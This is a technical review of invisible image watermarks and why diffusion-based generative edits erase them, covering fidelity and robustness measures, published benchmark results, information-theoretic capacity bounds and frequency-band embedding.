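# Designing image watermarks to survive generative editing: payload, fidelity and robustness

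## Invisible watermarks and what generative editing does to them

An invisible watermark hides a message in an image through small changes that viewers can't see. Artists and photographers use watermarks to claim ownership of their work, and AI companies use them to label what their models produce. Metadata attached to the image file can do the same job, but platforms and users often strip it, sometimes by accident. Stripping metadata leaves a watermark in place because the watermark is in the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that has marked over ten billion images and video frames.

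For years designers mostly tested watermarks against compression, cropping, resizing and similar processing. Generative editors instead redraw the picture. If a user uploads a photograph and types "make it evening", the result can look like the same photograph taken later in the day but retain almost none of the watermark, even though the user never tried to remove it.

### Encoder, decoder, key and payload

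Most current systems for marking finished images (post-hoc watermarks) consist of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and a message, called the payload, and outputs a nearly identical image. The decoder takes an image that may have changed since then and outputs its best estimate of the payload. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, write the two operations as

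$$\tilde{x} = E(x, m; k), \qquad \hat{m} = D(y; k)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $m$ is the payload, $k$ is a secret key, $\tilde{x}$ is the marked image, and $y$ is the version of $\tilde{x}$ that someone later checks, including any changes made to it. The decoder works without $x$, which the person checking usually does not have.

Developers train the encoder and decoder networks together. The encoder embeds bits in a training image, a "noise layer" damages the image with simulated compression or blur, and the decoder estimates the bits from the result. Training adjusts both networks to reduce reading errors while keeping the visible change small. This helps the watermark survive the kinds of damage in the noise layer, but its robustness to other kinds is unknown until tested.

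*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the payload, which is the information to convey, such as a user number or a timestamp, from the key, which determines the pattern that carries it. The key stays secret so that outsiders cannot create valid watermarks. Many neural systems have no separate key and rely on keeping the networks' parameters private.

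Watermark payloads are short. TrustMark, a general-purpose watermark, and VINE, a watermark trained to survive edits, each carry 100 bits. Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million users a unique ID. A zero-bit watermark carries no message, so a detector can only tell whether it is present.

### Detecting a watermark and reading its message

Detecting a watermark means deciding whether an image carries it, while reading it means recovering the payload, which tolerates far less damage. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 100-bit watermarks and counts an image as marked if at least 63 decoded bits match the expected message, so detection can succeed even if 37 are wrong. If an unmarked image's decoded bits behave like coin flips, 50 match on average, and 63 or more match less than 1% of the time.

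Suppose 70 of the 100 bits decoded from an edited image match the watermark's message. Random guessing would do that well only about four times in 100,000, so the watermark is almost certainly present. But 30 bits are wrong, so a person who did not already know the message could not read it. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits that let a decoder repair a small number of errors, but those bits use up part of the payload.

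The 63-bit rule works only for someone who knows which message to look for. To find out which user made an image, a service has to compare the decoded bits with every user's message, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match. Gowal and colleagues therefore treat detection and payload recovery as separate training problems in SynthID-Image.

### Four measures

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures how much the pixels have changed. For ordinary images with values from 0 to 255,

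$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. If the encoder shifts every value by 2, the MSE is 4 and the PSNR about 42 decibels. A shift of 5 gives about 34. Higher is better, and the formula counts a change in smooth sky the same as one in dense foliage, although a viewer is more likely to notice the change in the sky.

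LPIPS is designed to match human perception more closely than PSNR does. It passes both images through a pretrained vision network and measures the distance between the network's internal features. Identical images score 0, and lower is better. PSNR and LPIPS can rank watermarks differently. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that CIN had a better PSNR than TrustMark, at 43.2 decibels against 41.3. TrustMark did better on LPIPS, with a score of 0.0026, about a tenth of CIN's 0.027.

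Neither number is enough to determine whether a watermark is invisible. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR mainly to compare versions of their own model, and rely on people for the final decision. Their team compares marked and unmarked copies side by side, and the goal is a watermark they can spot little better than by guessing. Outside raters see one image at a time and look for flaws. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs are especially difficult, and standard test collections contain few of them.

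Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the decoder gets right. Guessing gives 50%, so an average of 55% means that very little of the message is left.

The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked images that the detector reports as marked. If it flags 10 of 10,000 unmarked photographs, the rate is 0.1%. Researchers usually fix this rate first and then report how many marked images the detector still finds. Bit accuracy alone can mislead. Lu and colleagues found that, after edits, the SSL watermark had higher bit accuracy than TrustMark but a lower detection rate at 0.1% false positives. The SSL decoder often matched more than 70% of the bits on images that had no watermark, so the threshold had to be very high. Rules like 63 matching bits out of 100 can therefore be unreliable, because they assume that unmarked images produce random bits. Gowal and colleagues avoid this assumption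 by measuring false positives on large sets of real unmarked images.

### Three quantities that compete

A designer wants a long payload, high fidelity (little visible change) and high robustness (reliable detection or reading after the image has changed), but these goals conflict. Invisibility limits how much the encoder may alter the image. A longer payload divides the allowed change among more bits, which makes each bit's signal weaker. Robustness requires a stronger or more redundant signal, which uses more of the allowed change. Gowal and colleagues remark that robust watermarking with a large payload would be trivial without the invisibility requirement.

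These measurements are from Lu and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of marked images still detected, at a 0.1% false positive rate, after edits with two instruction-following editors, InstructPix2Pix and the newer UltraEdit.

| Watermark | Payload (bits) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Detected after InstructPix2Pix | Detected after UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 30 | 27.4 | 0.188 | 83.5% | 7.5% |
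| CIN | 30 | 43.2 | 0.027 | 51.4% | 17.0% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 29.7 | 0.065 | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| TrustMark | 100 | 41.3 | 0.003 | 77.7% | 43.5% |
| VINE-Base | 100 | 40.5 | 0.003 | 96.3% | 80.9% |
| VINE-Robust | 100 | 37.3 | 0.006 | 97.5% | 86.9% |

The two VINE versions show the trade-off between robustness and fidelity most clearly because they share a design and a payload length. VINE-Robust, which had extra training on edits, scored six percentage points higher than the other version under UltraEdit. Its PSNR was about three decibels lower, which means roughly twice the mean squared change to the image.

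VINE-Base's fidelity is almost 11 decibels higher than StegaStamp's at the same payload, and its watermark also survives both editors more often. The trade-off between fidelity and robustness therefore applies within a given design, and a better encoder can improve both. However, VINE is a larger model that needs more memory and runs somewhat slower. In the MBRS row, the detection rate depends so heavily on the editor that a test with InstructPix2Pix alone would have made MBRS look fairly robust.

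### A diffusion edit, step by step

Many of these editors use diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noise into images by gradually removing the noise. A typical edit of an existing picture has four steps.

1. An encoder network (unrelated to the watermark's encoder) compresses the image into a latent representation, a smaller array of numbers $z_0$ from which a matching decoder can rebuild the picture approximately. Working in this latent space saves computation.

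2. The editor mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into the latent representation:

   $$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon$$

As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.5$, the image and the noise have equal weights of about 0.71. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.1$, the image's weight is 0.32 and the noise's is 0.95. The choice of $t$ sets the edit strength. A large change to the scene requires starting from a higher noise level, because the model can redraw only what the noise has obscured.

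3. The diffusion model removes the noise in a series of steps (Lu and colleagues used 50), while the text instruction steers each step. Where the noise has hidden detail, the model fills in detail that is plausible for such an image.

4. The decoder network turns the cleaned latent representation back into pixels.

The watermark enters step 2 as a faint part of $z_0$. Step 2 shrinks it by the same factor as the rest of the image and covers it with full-strength noise. A face or a roofline is still strong enough to guide the reconstruction in step 3, but the watermark usually is not. Because the model is trained to remove noise-like patterns, it is likely to remove a faint pattern with no visible meaning.

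Wu and colleagues tested the steps separately. They took images with readable VINE and TrustMark watermarks from an editor they had adapted to preserve watermarks, and passed them through a latent encoder and decoder without adding noise. At least 97.8% stayed detectable. When they added a modest amount of noise to otherwise unedited images and then removed it, TrustMark remained detectable in only 31.1%. Compression alone therefore did little harm, and most of the loss came from noising and redrawing. The loss also varied by watermark. In a similar test by Lu and colleagues, over a range of noise levels, detection was 9.2% for TrustMark and 91.0% for VINE-Base.

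Editors that follow text alone often alter the background, even when the instruction concerns one object and the background looks the same afterwards. Watermarks survive much more often when the editor also uses a mask, which marks the region to change and protects everything outside it. With the same UltraEdit model, Lu and colleagues detected the TrustMark watermark in 76.6% of images after masked edits and in 43.5% after unmasked ones.

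Not every editor follows the four steps. FLUX.1 Kontext, a 12-billion-parameter model, starts the new picture from noise and takes the encoded original as an input throughout. The original therefore reaches the model without added noise, and in principle its watermark does too. Derivations that assume everything passes through step 2 do not apply to such an editor without modification. In practice, Kontext's edits still destroy many watermarks.

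### Why compression and cropping do less damage

JPEG compression rounds off image data, and cropping removes part of the picture but leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. In both cases, the output still comes entirely from the original's pixel information, though some is lost, so a decoder can combine what remains of a signal that the encoder spread across the picture. Such operations also take little compute to simulate, so developers include them in the noise layer during training.

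A diffusion edit re-creates the picture. The output has to look right and match the instruction, but many slightly different pixel arrangements would do that, and nothing requires the model to reproduce the one that encoded the payload. Lu and colleagues also found that edits remove fine patterns and largely spare coarse ones, an effect they did not see with JPEG.

Wu and colleagues compared the effects of FLUX.1 Kontext edits and ordinary distortions on three watermarks: VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark, a 48-bit scheme for generated images. All three remained detectable after JPEG compression or blurring. After edits that changed the type of scene, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell to 16–24% for pictures of bedrooms and 34–42% for churches. For general photographs, where the edits also included lighting changes and small additions, it was 61–75%. Each setting had only 30 test images,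 edited twice, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall drop is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

An older editor, DiffusionCLIP, left 95–100% of the same kinds of watermark detectable. A claim that a watermark "survives editing" therefore needs to specify the editor and the kind of edit.

### Proposed guidelines

*When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu and colleagues, March 2026) and a companion paper, *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, March 2026), propose design guidelines for watermarks meant to survive generative edits. Both teams call their result tables hypothetical, and Qi and colleagues add that they did not run their full benchmark. The numbers were invented to look realistic, so they are not evidence. The proposals are still worth testing against other people's measurements, and a reader can check the mathematical derivations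 line by line. The papers share two authors and a university, so their agreement is not independent support.

Their main proposals are these:

- Align the signal with the representations that generators use. A watermark in latent space, or in features that an edit tends to keep, may last longer than one in raw pixels. Gu and colleagues concede that a sufficiently noisy edit can overwrite latent information too.
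- Use several scales. Qi and colleagues suggest spreading the signal over coarse and fine structure, in forms that a denoising model is likely to reproduce.
- Train on edits, or on cheap alterations that resemble them. Both papers recommend this with reservations. Real edits are expensive to include in training, and a watermark may become specialised to the editors it has met. Gu and colleagues want designers to state the edit strength they expect.
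- Embed the watermark during generation, for instance in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Qi and colleagues leave open how well this withstands a later edit with a new instruction. It also does nothing for photographs that already exist.
- Add other provenance signals, meaning other records of where an image came from. Cryptographically signed metadata and logs of edits can document an image's history in ways a watermark cannot, as long as nobody strips them.
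- Treat a missing watermark as ambiguous. Where people routinely use generative editors, its absence may mean only that someone edited the image. Gu and colleagues suggest checking for signs of a diffusion edit when no watermark turns up, though they regard reliable detection of such edits as an unsolved problem.

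## How much hidden information can survive an edit

A diffusion editor shrinks the uploaded image, adds random noise and redraws it. For a watermark decoder, this is like receiving a faint message over a noisy telephone line. Claude Shannon worked out in 1948 how many bits such a line can carry, and Qi et al. and Gu et al. apply his theory to watermarks. Their derivations lead to an upper limit on the payload that any decoder could recover after an edit of a given strength.

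### The edit as a noisy channel

Treat the marked image as a list of $d$ numbers, or coordinates, one for each colour value of each pixel. The watermark changes each coordinate by a small amount $w$ whose average square is $g^2$, so $g$ is the watermark's typical amplitude. The editor then keeps a share $a$ of the signal's power. This $a$ is the $\bar{\alpha}_t$ of the noising step: 1 means no noise and 0 means nothing but noise. A coordinate with original value $x$ becomes

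$$y = \sqrt{a}\,(x + w) + \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. In $y$ the watermark has power $g^2a$ and the noise has power $1-a$. By Shannon's formula, one coordinate can carry at most half the base-2 logarithm of one plus the ratio of those powers. Adding up all $d$ coordinates gives

$$I \le \frac{d}{2}\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2 a}{1-a}\right)$$

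$I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the noised image provides about the payload. It equals the payload length if the noised image determines every bit, and zero if it provides no information. The derivation gives the decoder every advantage, including the key, the noise level and the original image, which it can subtract.

So far the formula covers only the noising. The data-processing inequality extends it to the finished edit, because processing cannot add information about the payload that was missing from its input. The denoising model receives the noised image and the user's instruction. Its output may look far cleaner than its input, but the new detail comes from what the model learned from other pictures, which the payload did not influence. The ceiling therefore holds for any model and any prompt. Qi and colleagues ask whether fast editors,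 which denoise in only a few steps, preserve more of a watermark. The formula includes the starting noise level but not the number of steps.

All this assumes that all the editor's information about the original passes through the noise. The formula does not limit information that reaches the output another way, as can happen in FLUX.1 Kontext or outside the mask of a masked edit.

### A worked example

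A 512×512 colour image has $512 \times 512 \times 3 = 786{,}432$ coordinates. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range of 2. At a PSNR of 40 decibels, the mean squared change is $2^2/10^4 = 0.0004$, so $g$ is 0.02, or 1% of the range.

If the editor keeps half the signal power ($a = 0.5$), each coordinate can carry at most about 0.0003 bits, and the whole image about 227 bits. The limit for the whole image falls to 25 bits at $a = 0.1$ and to 2 bits at $a = 0.01$.

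Because the watermark is much weaker than the noise, the formula is nearly linear, and the ceiling at a PSNR of 40 decibels is close to $227 \times a/(1-a)$ bits. The ceiling depends on the watermark's total energy, $d g^2$. Lowering the PSNR by 6 decibels doubles the amplitude and roughly quadruples the ceiling, to about 900 bits at $a = 0.5$ and 100 at $a = 0.1$. Doubling an image's width and height also quadruples the ceiling at the same PSNR, provided the editor works at full resolution. Gu and colleagues derive the same factor, $a/(1-a)$, by calculating how hard the noise makes it to distinguish two copies of an image with different payloads.

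At $a = 0.5$, the pixel-space bound is 227 bits, more than twice the payload of VINE or TrustMark, so it does not rule out a 100-bit watermark. It begins to do so at around $a = 0.3$. Qi and colleagues argue that invisibility keeps the logarithm close to zero even for moderate edits. That is true of a single coordinate, but the bound adds up the contributions of 786,432 coordinates.

### Reading a 100-bit payload

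Fano's inequality converts missing information into a failure rate. If the payload has $L$ equally likely bits and the edited image reveals fewer than $L$ bits about it, the decoder has to guess the rest, and a guess at many bits is nearly always wrong somewhere. Precisely,

$$P(\text{misread}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{L}$$

With $L = 100$, every decoder misreads at least 74% of messages if the ceiling is 25 bits, and at least 97% if it is 2 bits. At 227 bits, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality sets no minimum error rate.

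A misread message may still have most of its bits right, but the average bit accuracy is limited. If $p$ is the average share of wrong bits, then $L\,(1 - h(p)) \le I$, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

A simple scheme gives each of the 100 bits its own 7,864 coordinates. To encode a 1, it adds a secret pattern of pluses and minuses to those coordinates, and to encode a 0, it adds the reverse pattern. The decoder again has the original, so it subtracts that and checks which pattern better fits what remains. The table compares the scheme's calculated accuracy with the theoretical limits, all at 40 decibels.

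| Retained share $a$ | Ceiling (bits) | Lowest possible misread rate | Highest possible bit accuracy | Simple scheme's bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 227 | no limit | 100% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 97% | 59% | 57% |

At $a = 0.5$, the simple scheme gets all 100 bits right in only about 2% of images, although the ceiling is more than double the payload. Error-correcting codes can close part of that gap. At $a = 0.1$, no decoder can recover most messages in full, but even the simple scheme gets about 72 bits right, above the 63 that Wu and colleagues required for detection.

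### When the noise goes into latent space

Many editors add noise to a latent representation. For a 512×512 image, this is often a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position. That gives 16,384 coordinates, 48 times fewer than in pixel space. The same formula applies, but $g$ is now the watermark's amplitude after the editor's encoder compresses the image. This amplitude depends on the watermark's shape.

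Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, illustrate the loss with an idealised encoder that keeps natural image structure and discards all other directions. A noise-like watermark spreads its energy evenly over every direction, so it would keep only one forty-eighth of that energy here. Its amplitude per coordinate stays at 0.02, but there are far fewer coordinates, so the ceiling drops to 4.7 bits at $a = 0.5$ and half a bit at $a = 0.1$. These figures show only the size of the effect, because real encoders are not simple projections and they rescale their outputs. However, Zhao and colleagues found that existing watermarks made a much smaller difference in latent space than in pixels.

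More of the watermark survives if the designer puts its energy where the encoder will keep it. To leave room for 100 bits at $a = 0.5$, the watermark needs a latent amplitude of about 0.09. Editors usually scale the latents so that typical values are around 1. At $a = 0.1$ the watermark needs an amplitude of 0.28, which would probably be visible once the decoder network turned the latents back into pixels.

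A faint pixel change may be able to produce a large latent change, because neural encoders respond disproportionately to certain tiny patterns. The same weakness lets small perturbations fool image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues note that a watermark aligned with such a pattern would better withstand noise in the latent space. The alignment would not help against noise added directly to pixels, and it might not help against an editor with a different encoder.

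Measurements suggest that the placement of a watermark's energy matters a great deal. TrustMark and VINE-Base have the same payload and nearly the same PSNR, so the pixel-space formula gives them similar ceilings. Yet VINE-Base remained detectable about ten times as often in the noising test by Lu and colleagues, a difference too large for total energy to explain.

### How far the argument reaches

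Gu and colleagues stress that the payload information decays towards zero as the edit gets stronger, but so does all information about the uploaded picture. At $a = 0$ the noised image retains nothing of the original, so a user who wanted to edit a particular photograph gets an unrelated picture. The theory is useful only at intermediate strengths, where the edit removes the payload but preserves the picture.

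That range is probably wide. A photograph whose values typically vary by 0.5 around their average has 625 times the power of a 40-decibel watermark. Its large shapes also span thousands of neighbouring pixels, and the model has learned in training what roofs and faces look like. Both help the model recover the scene at noise levels where a 100-bit payload exceeds the ceiling.

The bound does not determine how much further the payload falls below the ceiling during denoising. To address this, Qi and colleagues assume that each denoising step shrinks the difference between any two nearby inputs by a factor $\rho$ below 1, so after $n$ steps a watermark has shrunk by a factor of $\rho^n$. The assumption is plausible for faint patterns that look like noise, but as written it also covers two slightly different natural photographs. An editor that shrank every such difference would erase content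 that real editors keep.

An edit can also shrink a signal without erasing it. If two marked images still lead to different outputs, a sensitive enough decoder could in principle tell them apart, unless rounding to whole pixel values or fresh sampling noise hides the difference. By the data-processing inequality, denoising cannot add information about the payload, but experiments are needed to measure how much it removes.

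The most important restriction is that the derivation assumes a small signal $w$ added to a fixed picture $x$, and counts only the information in $w$. A generator could instead encode one bit by drawing a boat red or blue. The two versions differ greatly over a large area, and an editor that preserves the scene will tend to preserve the colour as well. A generator that starts from different random noise for different messages may produce entirely different pictures, in which case there is no small $w$ to bound.

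### A limit on detection

Fano's inequality limits how reliably a hidden message can be read. Zhao and colleagues prove a corresponding limit on how well any detector can tell a marked image from its unmarked original after Gaussian noise and redrawing. These are the same steps as in a diffusion edit, but without a new instruction.

Telling a marked image from an unmarked one after the edit is at least as hard as deciding which of two equally wide bell curves produced a single number. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the total size of the watermark divided by the noise level. When the curves overlap heavily, any detector, including those not yet invented, must miss many marked images or falsely flag many unmarked ones.

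The theorem assumes a limit on the watermark's total size, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that its level does not depend on the image. If the noise is added in a latent space, the calculation also needs a limit on how much the encoder enlarges the watermark. The result holds regardless of the watermark's other properties and of which model redraws the image. A companion theorem on image quality shows that a model that restores an unmarked picture well from noise will usually restore the marked version about as well. A watermark is therefore "provably removable" only if a model can still reproduce the picture at a noise level high enough to hide the watermark.

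In the worked example, the watermark's total size is $\sqrt{786{,}432 \times 0.0004}$, or 17.7. At $a = 0.1$ the curves are 5.9 standard deviations apart. An ideal detector with a 1% false-positive rate could still find almost every marked image, but any decoder would misread at least 74% of 100-bit messages. At $a = 0.01$ the curves are only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the same detector would find at most 29% of marked images. The limits are much lower for the noise-like watermark in the idealised latent space, where the detector would find at most 59% of marked images at $a = 0.5$ and 7% at $a = 0.1$.

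Zhao and colleagues also tested four post-hoc watermarks, and StegaStamp lasted longest. It changes images far more than the others, with a PSNR of 28.5 decibels on photographs, compared with 39 to 42 for the others. This agrees with the theorem, which implies that only a larger watermark can withstand more noise.

Zhao and colleagues make an exception for what they call semantic watermarks, which may change pixels by any amount as long as the picture looks similar and shows similar things. Their example is Tree-Ring, which places a pattern in a generator's starting noise and withstood their tests better. The theorem's guarantee of removal weakens as the pixel change grows, but that does not prove that such watermarks survive. They call the approach imperfect because the watermark becomes somewhat visible.

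### The older theory of hiding capacity

The channel formula applies when the decoder can subtract the original image. A real decoder doesn't have the original, which is hundreds of times more powerful than the watermark. Max Costa's 1983 paper *Writing on Dirty Paper* showed that the image still doesn't have to be counted as extra noise. Counting it that way would make the ceiling much lower.

Costa imagined someone writing on a sheet covered in spots. The reader cannot tell spots from ink, but the writer sees the spots beforehand and can adapt the writing to them. If both the spots and the later noise are Gaussian, the sheet can carry as much information as a clean one. A watermark encoder is like the writer because it has access to the image before embedding the message. In theory, a decoder without the original image could therefore approach the 227 bits that survive the noising step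 at $a = 0.5$, given Gaussian image statistics and very long codes.

Brian Chen and Gregory Wornell turned the idea into a practical method, quantization index modulation. To hide a bit in a pixel value, the encoder rounds the value to a multiple of some step, say 4. Even multiples (96, 104) stand for 0 and odd multiples (100, 108) for 1. A pixel of 101 becomes 104 to carry a 0, or 100 to carry a 1. If noise later turns 104 into 103, the decoder rounds it back to 104 and reads 0, without needing the original value of 101.

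Hiding data by rounding works as long as the noise stays below half a rounding step. Diffusion noise is far larger. At $a = 0.5$, its standard deviation relative to the surviving image is half the pixel range. A designer would have to round weighted sums over thousands of pixels, in which the noise partly cancels.

Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan modeled information hiding as a contest between a hider and an adversary, each with a limit on how much they may distort the image. The hiding capacity is the highest rate of hidden information the hider can guarantee, whatever the adversary does within that limit. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin use a similar model for steganography, where outsiders must not notice that a message exists, and also require the altered image to stay close to the marked one.

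Generative editing does not meet that requirement. An editor that turns noon into evening may change nearly every pixel by a large amount and still satisfy the user. A capacity calculated for small distortions is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden information survives such an edit.

Researchers were estimating how much hidden data an image can carry long before neural watermarks. *Capacity of the watermark channel* (Barni, Bartolini and colleagues, 1999) studied watermarks that change each of an image's frequency coefficients in proportion to that coefficient's size. Miller, Doërr and Cox used Costa's principle in *Applying Informed Coding and Embedding to Design a Robust, High Capacity Watermark*. Their code has many different signals for the same message, and the encoder picks one that suits the image. They embedded 1,380 bits in images of 240×368 pixels, or one bit for every 64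 pixels. In tests on 2,000 images, the watermark withstood added noise, blurring, contrast changes and lossy compression.

### How far current systems fall below capacity

Recent neural watermarks carry a few hundred bits at most. Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, calculated how many bits an image could carry in principle. A minimum PSNR confines the marked image to a ball around the original, and every distinct image inside the ball could stand for a different message. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of images in the ball. For a plain grey 256×256 image at 40 decibels, the capacity is about 600,000 bits.

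Requiring the watermark to survive later changes reduces this capacity, because a crop or a compression step can make two different marked images identical. Petrov and colleagues estimate that almost 100,000 bits remain even under the most severe crop they considered. That estimate is heuristic, so they also derived a deliberately pessimistic one at 42 decibels, which gives 904 bits under the same crop and more than 26,000 under a simplified form of JPEG. Allowing for a decoder that lacks the original image reduces the unrestricted capacity by only about another 10,000 bits, in line with Costa's result.

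Real systems may carry less than theory allows because their task is harder than the theory assumes. To test this, the team retrained Video Seal, a 256-bit neural watermark, on a single grey image with no distortions and no quality requirement except small pixel changes. It learned to hide 512 bits without error, but at 1,024 it recovered only 90% of them correctly. An encoder and a decoder of one linear layer each handled 2,048 bits without error at 40 decibels, and a hand-built rounding scheme reached 456,509 bits at 42 decibels. Video Seal's limit in this test clearly came from the network or its training.

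The team then built Chunky Seal, a version of Video Seal with an encoder about 90 times larger and a decoder 23 times larger. It carries 1,024 bits with an average bit accuracy of 99.2% across ordinary distortions, compared with 99.3% for the original. At its training resolution of 256×256, that is one bit per 64 pixels, the same density Miller and colleagues reached with a hand-designed code. Unlike that code, Chunky Seal also withstands cropping and rotation. Its PSNR is slightly better than Video Seal's, but its LPIPS is more than four times as high (0.0085 against 0.0019), which Petrov and colleagues call only slightly higher.

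Their calculations cover linear distortions, one at a time, but not generative edits. For a 256×256 image at 40 decibels, the pixel-space noising formula gives a ceiling of 57 bits at $a = 0.5$, compared with almost 100,000 for the severe crop. Spare capacity under cropping therefore doesn't imply spare capacity under generative editing.

Gesny and Giboulot (2026) dispute the need for larger networks in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*. They examined the decoders of Video Seal, TrustMark and the related PixelSeal, and found that each one behaves much like a set of parallel noisy channels. Each channel carries a value that is either positive or negative, so it can deliver at most one bit, however clean the image is. The decoders also compute many internal values that carry no part of the message.

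Gesny and Giboulot removed PixelSeal's last layer and trained the rest of the architecture to use all its internal values. This raised capacity from 256 bits to 656 at the same PSNR of 48 decibels, with a somewhat worse LPIPS (0.0047 against 0.0034). Both systems used binary signals in this comparison, so the gain came from using values that the standard design wastes. The new system kept its roughly 2.5-fold advantage after diffusion models regenerated the images, but Gesny and Giboulot did not test edits that follow instructions.

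The 656 bits are a capacity calculated from bit accuracy, not the length of a message that has been read back. An ideal error-correcting code could approach this capacity. Gesny and Giboulot insist on the distinction because bit accuracy makes long payloads look more reliable than they are. At 99.7% accuracy, more than half of all 256-bit messages contain at least one wrong bit.

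## Spreading the watermark across frequency bands

The gap between TrustMark and VINE-Base suggests that it matters which frequencies carry a watermark's energy. Broad shading that varies slowly across a picture is low frequency, while fine texture is high frequency. Qi and colleagues advise using several scales at once, and measurements support part of that advice. Edits usually preserve coarse patterns better than fine ones, but there is less evidence that extra copies in other bands help.

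### Splitting an image into bands

The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. For one colour channel $x$ of $N \times N$ pixels,

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{p,q} x(p,q)\, e^{-2\pi i (up + vq)/N}$$

The number $F(u,v)$ gives the strength and position of the wave that completes $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it. In a 512-pixel image, a wave with $u = 4$ repeats every 128 pixels, and the finest wave, with $u = 256$, repeats every 2 pixels. A band is the set of waves within a range of frequencies, and it forms a ring on a plot with zero frequency at the centre.

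The discrete cosine transform works similarly but uses only cosines, so every coefficient is a real number. JPEG applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds the coefficients for fine detail most heavily.

A wavelet transform also records where the detail lies in the picture. The simplest version replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with one average and three differences. A block with 100 and 104 in its top row and 102 and 110 in its bottom row has an average of 104, a horizontal difference of −3, a vertical difference of −2 and a diagonal difference of 1. Those four numbers are enough to rebuild the block exactly. The averages form a half-size copy of the picture, which the transform can split again.

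The squared coefficients of a suitably scaled Fourier or cosine transform have the same sum as the squared pixel values (Parseval's theorem). A change of a given energy therefore produces the same PSNR in any frequency band, although it may be visible to viewers in only some bands.

### Spread-spectrum watermarking

Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian and colleagues adapted spread-spectrum radio to watermarking in *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (1997). A spread-spectrum transmitter sends a weak signal over many frequencies at once. A receiver with the pattern can add up the traces, while jamming any one frequency disrupts little of the signal.

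Cox and colleagues took the cosine transform of a whole image and chose the 1,000 largest coefficients, leaving out the average brightness. They changed each coefficient $v_i$ to

$$v_i' = v_i\,(1 + \alpha x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are secret random numbers with a typical size of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A coefficient of 2,000 therefore shifts by about 200, and one of 50 by about 5. Their detector subtracts the original image and correlates what remains with the secret numbers. An undamaged watermark scores about 32, the square root of 1,000. Unrelated watermarks score around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so the right one can lose much of its strength and still stand out.

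In photographs, the largest coefficients are mostly at low frequencies. Cox and colleagues put the watermark in them because processing that ruins a picture's strongest components usually ruins the picture too. Generative editing weakens that argument because changing a scene from noon to evening, for example, greatly alters the broad shading without ruining the picture.

An encoder can repeat a payload across frequency bands by writing each bit's secret pattern into low-, middle- and high-frequency coefficients. The decoder then combines the evidence from all three bands.

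### What edits do to each band

The noising step of a diffusion edit adds the same average power to every Fourier coefficient, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Any difference between bands must come from the compression into latent space and the redrawing.

While designing VINE, Lu and colleagues tested which frequency bands survive editing. They added a constant value to a ring of Fourier coefficients in the low, middle or high band and turned the result back into an image. They then applied the same edit to this image and the unmarked original, and subtracted one output's spectrum from the other's. Averaged over 1,000 images, the edits typically removed the middle and high rings and left the low ring largely intact. Pixelation and defocus blur had a similar effect, but JPEG compression and saturation changes did not. VINE's training therefore uses blur as a substitute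 for edits, since it takes less computation. Lu and colleagues suggest that text-to-image models learn mainly the overall content and structure that text prompts describe, and smooth out other details.

The comparison isolates the added pattern from the rest of the edit, but its results are plots of spectra. A remnant too faint to see on a plot might still be readable to a decoder that adds up thousands of coefficients. Qi and colleagues define a number that would make the comparison more exact, the spectral retention ratio:

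$$\rho_\Omega = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_\Omega \mathcal{F}(\tilde{x} - \tilde{x}_{\text{base}})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_\Omega \mathcal{F}(x_w - x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x_w$ is the marked copy. Their edited versions, $\tilde{x}_{\text{base}}$ and $\tilde{x}$ respectively, are made with the same instruction and the same random noise. The operator $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $P_\Omega$ keeps only the band $\Omega$. A ratio of 0.5 means that half the watermark's energy in that band remains. The message may still be unreadable, because a tiny difference in the input can change how the editing model draws a leaf, which adds energy to the numerator that carries none of the message.

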